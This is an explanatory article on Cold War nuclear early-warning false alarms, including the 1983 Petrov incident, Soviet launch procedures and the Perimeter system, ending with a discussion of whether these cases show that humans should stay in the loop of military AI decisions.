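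| Posture | What leaders wait for | Worst result of a false alarm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | data from satellites and radars | a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked | minutes to decide |
| Launch under attack | the first nuclear explosions | higher readiness, but no launch | missiles and communications must work under bombardment |
| Retaliation after absorbing a strike | the end of the attack | higher readiness, but no launch | enough missiles and commanders must survive |

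American officials have used these terms more loosely. In the late 1970s they adopted "launch under attack", which could mean firing before any explosion. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command cited by the National Security Archive, thought this option weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The United States has kept its land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes, which allows a president to launch on warning but does not require it.

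Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two main reasons. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union did not need to launch on warning. Without radars far outside its borders, it would also have detected incoming missiles late. Satellites could later confirm an attack independently, but they gave Soviet leaders little more time to decide.

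A government that needs only a few of its missiles to survive an attack is under less pressure to fire early. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to a policy of launching under attack, which required missiles that could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

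### The Soviet sequence

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes five steps that the leadership would have followed in a suspected attack:

1. Satellites or radars raised an alarm, which the system graded as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Higher command centres assessed it, although some alarms seem to have gone all the way up automatically.
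2. The duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, set up a conference call over a secure network named Kavkaz. It probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" or Cheget. This command opened the channels through which a launch order could pass, but did not order a launch.
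4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it. They might not have retaliated for a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

The wait in the fourth step gave the main protection against a false alarm, because a faulty satellite cannot produce a nuclear explosion. It also let leaders send the preliminary command fairly readily, because the command did not commit them to anything. But the wait was a matter of policy. Podvig notes that the system was technically capable of launch on warning, so frightened leaders could have skipped the wait.

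His account relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because there are almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents. He is confident that the most serious incidents are known, but some details of the procedure, including who had to join the call, remain uncertain.

### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

If the Soviet Union waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, a strike could kill its leaders before they gave the order. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter to address this danger. Its command missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

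A reserve command post could launch the command missiles only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command. The post still had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

The nickname "Dead Hand" refers to a version of the system that, once people had activated it, would issue the launch order without further human involvement when sensors showed that the conditions were met. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss using such a mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy about it, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. According to Podvig, the same documents show that the idea did not have enough support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

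The National Security Archive also describes Perimeter as a "semi-automatic" system, in which a few officers in a deep bunker would launch the command missiles. Blair was uneasy that so few people, surrounded by so much automation, would control the launch orders. They would also have been deciding in terrible conditions, cut off from their superiors and with little reason to refuse. There is good evidence that a person kept control of the final step in the Soviet period, but it does not establish how much freedom that person had. Only Russian records could show how the system has developed since.

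Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who expects retaliation to happen even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a possible missile attack after detecting the rising moon. A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, so the echo can appear to come from a later pulse and a much closer object.

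This alarm has become more dramatic in retelling. Wright gives the popular version, in which NORAD received signals of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. He notes that accounts differ on whether the officers stayed calm. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways.

Declassified records describe a calmer reaction. The radar had not predicted where any missiles would land, and NORAD and SAC both treated the alarm as false before an investigation identified the moon as the cause. Engineers found a reliable fix within weeks. Wright's more important point is that no one had thought of the moon when designing the system, and the problem appeared only once the radar was in use.

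### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed an attack by as many as 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum. Odom forwarded the memorandum with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

NORAD had been testing new software with a simulated attack. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system, but part of the simulation reached the live warning computers. The NORAD crew could not immediately tell that the warning was false, because the data were meant to look like a real attack.

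Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed that it did not match the screens. The screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but this contradicts both accounts.

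The response went as far as a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes of a "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no American nuclear forces were ordered to raise their alert. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, and Carter's staff could easily have checked a false statement. Later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their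 engines.

The Pentagon told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that Pentagon investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

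The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, privately thought this reply insulting. He wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown, by contrast, told Carter that the incident was reassuring overall because people had caught the error in time.

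### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles flying towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Meanwhile the SAC duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tanker aircraft and had them start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

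Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the call also set off standard precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way and stayed up for several hours.

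On 6 June, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when the false warnings recurred, and SAC crews started their engines a second time. GAO lists another threat assessment conference for this event, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reported that the alarm did not reach that level.

Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so that "000" might become "002" or "200". Engineers later could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, according to Brown's report to Carter.

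The system's design contributed to the false alarms at least as much as the faulty chip did. NORAD tested its lines with attack messages, did not check them properly before sending them, and had no display showing what it was sending. Afterwards it changed the message format, added checks and installed a display. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the sensor data before alerting the bombers, except in certain conditions. NORAD also stopped using the computer system as its main source of warnings for other command posts, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980). In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued after these changes.

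The best-known story from this period may date from June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House official, recalled that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom told him that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits the hour of the call, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250.

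Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because starting engines is a long way from ordering an attack. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgments are compatible because the American officers knew that their bombers were only preparing to escape, but Soviet officers who saw this could have suspected an attack and raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had similar safeguards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that they could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

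After the officers had decided that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the cause. This worried Senators Hart and Goldwater, who asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after faulty data.

### Soviet alarms and an order that almost everyone ignored

Almost two years before the American test data caused an alarm, a Soviet officer made a similar mistake. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles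 were due to land.

In March 1979 a Soviet system treated an American missile's flight path, which operators used for calibration, as a real launch. Podvig reports that neither alarm started the retaliation procedure. He does not explain how the officers found either error, but operators generally knew the equipment was unreliable and tended to doubt its warnings.

Soviet officers showed the same scepticism towards a mistaken order. In the mid-1970s a technical fault caused about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles, to receive an automatic order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of the centres decided that the order was an error and did not follow the standard procedure. One division put its unit on alert.

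The order was to raise readiness, not to launch, so the one division that obeyed could not have started a war by itself. But an organisation with many command posts needs every one of them to recognise a mistake. If each of thirty centres independently had a one in thirty chance of obeying a false order, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The same scepticism would have been a problem if the order had been genuine.

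### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before, and the radar system apparently raised an alarm.

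Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably did not reach the radar operators. It is not clear who recognised the error or how far up the chain the alarm went, though a command centre in Moscow seems to have received it. The news agency Interfax reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

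The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear suitcase during the incident to speak to military leaders, which is why people often say the launch brought the world close to nuclear war. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated Yeltsin's terminal to him a day later. Yeltsin may also have welcomed the chance to look in command while his army was struggling in Chechnya.

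Even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, the procedure would have allowed the leaders only to send the preliminary command and wait. No account suggests that they sent it. Afterwards Norway changed how it notified other countries of launches.

### Russia's doctrine since 2020

Russia's nuclear doctrine allows launch on warning, so Russia may no longer wait for explosions before using nuclear weapons. In the 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use them on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment also allows their use on reliable data about a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means".

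Podvig thinks that Russia may have written this partly to make attackers less certain of its response, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. Soviet planners' reasons for preferring to wait still apply, and Russia can reserve the right to fire early without planning to do so. But the 2024 wording covers aircraft as well as missiles, so more kinds of warning could now meet the condition. If Russian leaders did intend to act on sensor data alone, they would lose the main safeguard that, in Podvig's view, made the false alarms of September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty, and of 1995 less dangerous than people usually suppose.

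## The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and many people now credit him with preventing a nuclear war. That claim is doubtful, though not absurd, because the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

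*The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010) gives the fullest account of the night, based on interviews with Petrov. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Поздеев, 2019) contains recollections by several Soviet generals who dealt with the alarm. It was compiled for the centenary of Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence and space-defence troops.

### A satellite system in a hurry

The satellite system, Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), had formally entered service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Its satellites followed elongated orbits and watched the American missile fields in turn. Podvig counts seven working satellites that September, while *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives nine.

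Each satellite viewed the missile fields along the edge of the Earth, so that the heat of a rising rocket would stand out against black space. A computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow, compared each bright object with the known features of a rocket flare and discarded those that did not match. The satellites also carried a backup optical telescope, but its picture was so dim that operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could use it.

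The Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service to catch up with the Americans. Hoffman reports that superiors told Petrov's team to overlook the system's shortcomings, saying engineers would fix them later. Of the first thirteen satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than a hundred days.

Petrov knew these problems well. He was 44, more an engineer than a soldier, and deputy head of the department that maintained the system's software. He normally worked at a desk in a nearby building, but twice a month he worked a twelve-hour shift as commander to stay familiar with the system.

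### The night at Serpukhov-15

One satellite was sending the computer more than thirty objects to examine that night, instead of the usual fifteen to twenty. Petrov attributed this to the satellite's unusually sensitive sensor. The missile fields were passing from daylight into dusk, which the operators knew could confuse the system.

At 12:15 a.m. a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" and a siren sounded. The system reported one missile from an American base and rated the detection highly reliable. The operators jumped up and looked at Petrov, who ordered them back to their seats to check the satellite and the computer. A full check would take ten minutes. Neither Petrov nor the specialists in the dark room could see a missile through the telescope. Before the checks finished, Petrov telephoned the duty officer at the early-warning headquarters and reported a false alarm, and the officer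 did not ask why.

Petrov was still holding the telephone two minutes after the first alarm when the system reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the computer automatically alerted higher levels of the military. Petrov later said his legs had felt weak. He told the duty officer again that the alarm was false.

Podvig reports that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. A search for faulty parts would not reveal the problem, because nothing had broken and the program was misreading an unusual pattern of light. The lack of visual confirmation was the only evidence from the system itself suggesting that the alarm was false.

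Accounts differ on how useful the radar readings could have been to Petrov. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions that ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. Hoffman agrees that the radars had confirmed nothing, but writes that it was probably too early for them to detect anything. The timing supports Hoffman. A missile would have taken about 35 minutes to arrive, and Soviet radars would have detected it only in the last 7 to 15 minutes, or 20 to 28 minutes after launch. Petrov made both reports within the first few minutes. Empty radar screens could have reassured his superiors later, but they were almost no help to him when he had to decide.

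### Where the witnesses disagree

| Account | Date | What the system reported | How far the alarm went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, as told to Hoffman | night shift of 26 September | five missiles | automatically to higher levels |
| General Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit | night of 25–26 September | single missiles | to the early-warning headquarters |
| General Votintsev | July 1983 | a mass launch | Petrov kept it from leaving his command post |
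| General Gavrilin, who took part in the inquiry | none given | a threat of the highest level | it stayed inside the early-warning system |
| Podvig | 26 September | several missiles | apparently to the General Staff |

Hoffman's dates would put the alarm in the early hours of 27 September, which is probably a mistake. Votintsev's July date is harder to dismiss because a semi-official Russian history gives the same month. But he names Petrov as the duty officer, so he is almost certainly describing the same event, and Sobinov, who went to the command post that night, remembers it happening in September. Votintsev's "mass launch" also conflicts with the accounts of both men who were there. Interviews with Petrov differ even on simple details such as how many people were present. Hoffman describes a dozen specialists on the main floor, while a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal describes 80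 technicians and 40 officers jumping to their feet.

How far the alarm travelled matters more than the date. Sobinov and Gavrilin could both be right if it reached the headquarters of the early-warning system but not the country's main command posts. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list, also says the alarm stopped at the headquarters. If so, Petrov's report may have stopped it, and so mattered more than sceptics allow. If the alarm went straight to the General Staff, as Podvig thinks, Petrov could not have held it back, but the officers there evidently did not act on it.

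### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov told Hoffman that he acted on a gut instinct. He was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, he said in the Sun Journal interview, and found the next fifteen minutes terrifying. But he had several good reasons for doubt:

- Five missiles made no military sense. His training had taught him that a nuclear war would begin with a massive strike. The United States had a thousand land-based intercontinental missiles, and an attack with five of them would have left the Soviet Union able to destroy it in return.
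- A surprise attack seemed unlikely. He thought that the consequences of a nuclear war would deter both sides, and privately did not believe his leaders' talk of America as the enemy.
- The system was new and known to make mistakes.
- Nobody could see a missile through the telescope.

The small number of missiles gave Petrov a strong reason to doubt the alarm, but that number was partly luck. Forden and colleagues think each reported launch came from a different cloud reflecting sunlight. If so, more clouds could have produced more false missiles, making the alarm look more like the attack Petrov had trained for.

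Many in Moscow did not share his view that a surprise attack was unlikely. In March, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 1 September, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Europe, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. NATO was also planning Able Archer 83, a tactical nuclear weapons exercise that Soviet leaders worried would be a cover for an invasion. Hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

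Petrov's explanations of his decision changed somewhat over the years. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, points out that in some interviews he gave the lack of visual confirmation as a reason, while in others he said he was not allowed to use what the visual operators saw. Hoffman's version, in which the telescope observations counted toward the decision, agrees with Podvig's.

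Petrov seems most likely to have followed his instructions, although people often say he broke the rules. A profile on the EA Forum says he defied military protocol, and the Sun Journal reports that he had written the emergency protocol himself and knew it required him to report an attack. PIR Center maintains that his job was only to report the alarm, not to analyse the situation. But Sobinov, his commander, insists in Поздеев's book that Petrov and his crew followed their instructions correctly, and Forden and colleagues also describe checking satellite warnings as the centre's task. If the computer sent alarms upwards by itself, a duty officer could mainly add an opinion on whether to believe them.

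Giving that opinion still took courage. Oko's designers were especially proud that computers, not people, assessed the data, as Podvig noted in an earlier article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Petrov was contradicting them when a mistake could have been catastrophic.

### Sunlight over Montana

Forden and colleagues calculated the position of the satellite, Cosmos 1382, at the time of the alarm. Seen from there, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have been directly in line with the sun. They think high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

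Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so the reflection is weak. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent a much stronger beam towards the sensor. The designers had chosen the edge-on view partly because a long stretch of air would absorb most reflected sunlight, but light from high clouds passed through much less air. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess because they did not know for certain that there were high clouds over Montana that day.

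The official inquiry reached a compatible conclusion. According to Podvig, a high-level commission reported to the defence minister that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Votintsev blamed a program that could not cope with increased solar activity. Gavrilin blamed the satellite's view crossing the line between day and night, and compared the effect to a driver's momentary blindness on leaving a dark tunnel.

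Gavrilin's recollections suggest that the inquiry was also a fight over blame. Votintsev led the group that worked near Serpukhov, although his own troops had operated the system. He wanted to clear the crews and blame the developers and the department that had ordered the system, while the chief designer's representatives blamed the crews. Gavrilin, then a colonel from the ordering department, says he argued with Votintsev for three days and nights before the general accepted his explanation. He may exaggerate his own part, but his account helps explain how an inquiry into a software fault could have threatened the duty officer.

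Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also apparently began keeping a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, according to Forden and colleagues. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so a single reflection would not blind both satellites.

### What happened to Petrov

Petrov's superiors praised his judgement but did not reward him. Sobinov recalls that Votintsev visited the command post soon after the alarm and did not criticise the crew. Petrov nevertheless received a reprimand for not filling in his logbook during the alarm, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. He believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat, which fits Gavrilin's description of the designers' side. But he denied that anyone had persecuted him, and he continued to work shifts in the bunker.

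Petrov received no further promotion and left the military in 1984. He then worked for a technical organisation that dealt with satellites, until he retired in 1993 to care for his wife, who had a brain tumour. After she died he had to borrow money for her funeral, which he repaid by working as a security guard on a building site. PIR Center claims that the army discharged him for revealing the incident without permission. This is doubtful, because he left nine years before the story became public, and PIR Center itself credits Votintsev with first telling it, in 1993.

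Petrov became better known abroad than in Russia. He received an award from the Association of World Citizens in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013. He died at his home outside Moscow in May 2017, aged 77, but his death was not widely known until September. He received the Future of Life Award posthumously in 2018.

### Did he save the world?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* states the popular claim cautiously, writing that his decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". Petrov himself never claimed to have prevented one, as far as Podvig knows. Suppose he had wrongly confirmed the attack. A nuclear war would then have required at least three more mistakes:

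1. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would all have had to accept the alarm.
2. The political and military leaders would have had to believe it and send the preliminary command, which let a launch order reach the missiles but did not launch anything.
3. They would then have had to order a launch without waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, as their procedure normally required.

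The higher centres also had reason to doubt the alarm, because they knew that Oko was unreliable, and false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. They also had more time than Petrov. If the attack had been real, the radars should have detected the first missile by about 12:45, and it should have landed by 12:50. The mistake would therefore have become obvious within about 35 minutes, unless the leaders had already fired.

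Podvig finds no evidence that the higher centres were ready to treat the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. He thinks they would probably have recognised it as false whatever Petrov said, and that they would at most have sent the preliminary command. He concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated".

Vasily Lata, a retired general quoted by PIR Center, says that Oko was still being tested and that the military had not yet connected it to the system for controlling nuclear forces. This is hard to reconcile with Oko's formal entry into service in 1982 and Votintsev's statement that the complete system went on combat duty that year. PIR Center's article is right that Petrov had no power to launch missiles, but his report could still have influenced the people who did.

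The popular claim also assumes that another officer would have confirmed the attack. Petrov worked two of the roughly sixty twelve-hour shifts each month, so he had about a one in thirty chance of being on duty. It was fortunate that someone who knew the software so well was there. But other operators also distrusted the equipment, and five missiles would have looked just as odd to anyone with the same training.

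### What a confirmed report might have changed

The best reply to Podvig starts with how weak the evidence is. Witnesses disagree about how far the alarm went, and finding no record that the General Staff considered acting is only weak evidence that it did not. In his article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig called it "certain" that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he called this only likely. He also conceded in the earlier article that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or kept silent.

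The men who would have decided whether to launch were also frightened. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary, had kidney failure, and Hoffman describes him as paranoid. He and his colleagues feared a sudden strike that would kill the whole leadership before it could leave the Kremlin. That fear would have made it especially hard to wait for explosions before launching, and nothing technical prevented them from launching sooner.

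In Поздеев's book, Votintsev says that the false data could have led Soviet leaders to order a nuclear strike on the United States, and that this would have meant general nuclear war. He knew the warning system far better than most, so his view deserves attention. But he did not control the missiles, and he had spent his career building a system whose value depended on leaders acting on its warnings. He also uses a Russian term for the strike that Podvig translates as "launch under attack", and such a launch would still have required nuclear explosions first.

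A false confirmation from Petrov could also have made the later checks less independent than they appear. The early-warning headquarters passed on its own assessment along with the alarm, so officers higher up would have heard that specialists had checked the system, found no fault and believed the attack was real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the three higher centres had a 10% chance of believing the alarm after Petrov called it false, but a 50% chance if he had confirmed it. All three would then have believed it in 0.1% of cases with his actual report, and in 12.5% with a false confirmation. If leaders who believed the alarm had a 1% chance of firing without waiting for explosions, the risk of nuclear war would have been one in 100,000 with his actual report and one in 800 with a false confirmation, or 125 times as high.

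## Whether the false alarms show that people should stay in the loop

Whether or not Petrov prevented a war, writers on military AI often use his case to argue that a person should stand between a machine's warning and a decision to kill. Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place, and answers: "Whatever it was programmed to do." The argument has three premises:

1. Complex systems fail in ways that their designers did not foresee.
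2. People caught the false alarms by using knowledge that the warning systems lacked.
3. A machine in their place would have followed its program and treated the warning as real.

If all three are true, and future systems resemble the old ones, a person should make the final decision.

In Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), the retired American officer Christopher Heatherly turns this into a rule he calls "Petrov's Law", under which people would make the final decision to take or preserve life. He imagines an AI that receives the false report of 1983, accepts it and passes it to a General Staff, which is too remote to spot the error and launches its missiles. But Heatherly assumes much of what the story is meant to prove, because he has the AI, the staff and the leaders all accept the alarm, and nobody waits for an explosion to confirm it.

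### Normal accidents

The premise about unforeseen failures is the best supported. The designers of the Greenland radar did not think of the moon, and Oko's software could not correctly interpret sunlight on high clouds. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such failures keep happening because accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts that seem unrelated affect each other, and tight coupling makes one failure lead to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

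His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

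The American warning system had both properties. In 1979 a software test put a false attack on live screens, and in 1980 a routine check of telephone lines did the same when a chip failed. Each time, officers had only minutes to find out why the screens showed an attack.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and a more optimistic one against the history of American nuclear weapons. The optimistic theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from their mistakes. Sagan found that the record of near-accidents fitted Perrow's theory better. Backups made the system more complex and sometimes caused problems themselves, and organisations had reasons to hide their errors instead of learning from them. Podvig, citing Sagan, thinks secrecy also limits what the organisations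 that run nuclear weapons can learn from false alarms.

The US Navy's submarine record is good evidence for the optimists. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armies could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, but SUBSAFE shows that "inevitable" accidents can become very rare.

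Nobody can easily check how rare such failures are. Podvig reports that Soviet engineers designed their command system to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers can design to such a target, but no test could confirm that they met it. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

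Perrow's theory supports the first premise, but it does not by itself show that a person should stay in the loop. The operators at Three Mile Island were in the loop, and they made some mistakes because they could not tell what the reactor was doing. Perrow thought that people should accept the risks of such systems, shut them down or radically redesign them. Scharre connects the theory to human control by arguing that requiring a person to approve each action loosens the coupling, much as a pause in trading stops a falling stock market. Requiring approval has this effect only if the person has time to understand the problem.

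### What exposed the false alarms

| False alarm | What exposed it | Could a simple program have made the same check? |
|---|---|---|
| Moon over Greenland, 1960 | the radar predicted no landing points | yes |
| Test data, November 1979 | satellites and radars had detected nothing | yes, if it received the sensor data separately |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | no sensor detections, random numbers, screens that disagreed | yes |
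| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | too few missiles, a system known to be unreliable, nothing visible through the telescope | partly |

The three American false alarms are better evidence for the value of independent sensors than for the value of human judgment, because the officers mainly compared one source of data with another. Software can do this well, and NORAD added automatic checks after 1980. The officers still deserve credit, because nobody had programmed those checks beforehand.

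Petrov's case fits the second premise better. He knew how nuclear war was supposed to start and how badly Oko worked, and neither fact was in the satellite data. A programmer could have set the computer to treat any report of fewer than fifty missiles as doubtful, but that rule is much easier to think of in hindsight.

The rule could also be wrong. Scharre notes that the single Norwegian rocket of 1995 could have looked like a warhead meant to explode high above Russia and blind its satellites before a larger attack. Petrov's main reason for doubt was therefore good but not conclusive, and an enemy who knew that officers ignored small attacks could exploit that habit.

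The third premise is true in that a machine follows its program, but the program need not tell it to launch missiles whenever a satellite reports an attack. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, and a machine with the same instruction would also have waited in 1983. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that early warning already relies heavily on automation, most of which is needed to alert people quickly. The argument for keeping people in the loop is about the last steps before a launch, where a poorly written program could do far more harm.

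### How likely an alarm is to be real

How much an officer should doubt an alarm depends partly on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surprise attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the sensors detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm once a century. Over 100,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensors would detect 99, and 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be real.

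If a crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10, there would be 10,000 attacks in 100,000 such years, and the sensors would detect 9,900 of them. There would still be 1,000 false alarms, so 91% of alarms would be real. An alarm that was probably false before the crisis would now probably be real, even though the equipment and what appears on the screen are the same.

If *a* is the yearly chance of an attack and *f* is the number of false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real is 0.99*a* ÷ (0.99*a* + *f*).

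| Yearly chance of attack | False alarm once a century | Once a decade | Twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 50% | 5% |

The last column may be closest to American experience. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counted six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 through 1980, or two a year. At that rate, only about one in 21 alarms would be real, even in a crisis. But officers recognized many false alarms within minutes. The relevant rate includes only false alarms that remain as convincing as a real attack until leaders have to decide, and it is presumably much lower.

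Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack, since no country has used nuclear weapons against another that also had them. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that estimates based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy", and asks how leaders should allow for that when the stakes are so high. In the first column, a tenfold error in the chance of attack changes the result from 9% to 50%.

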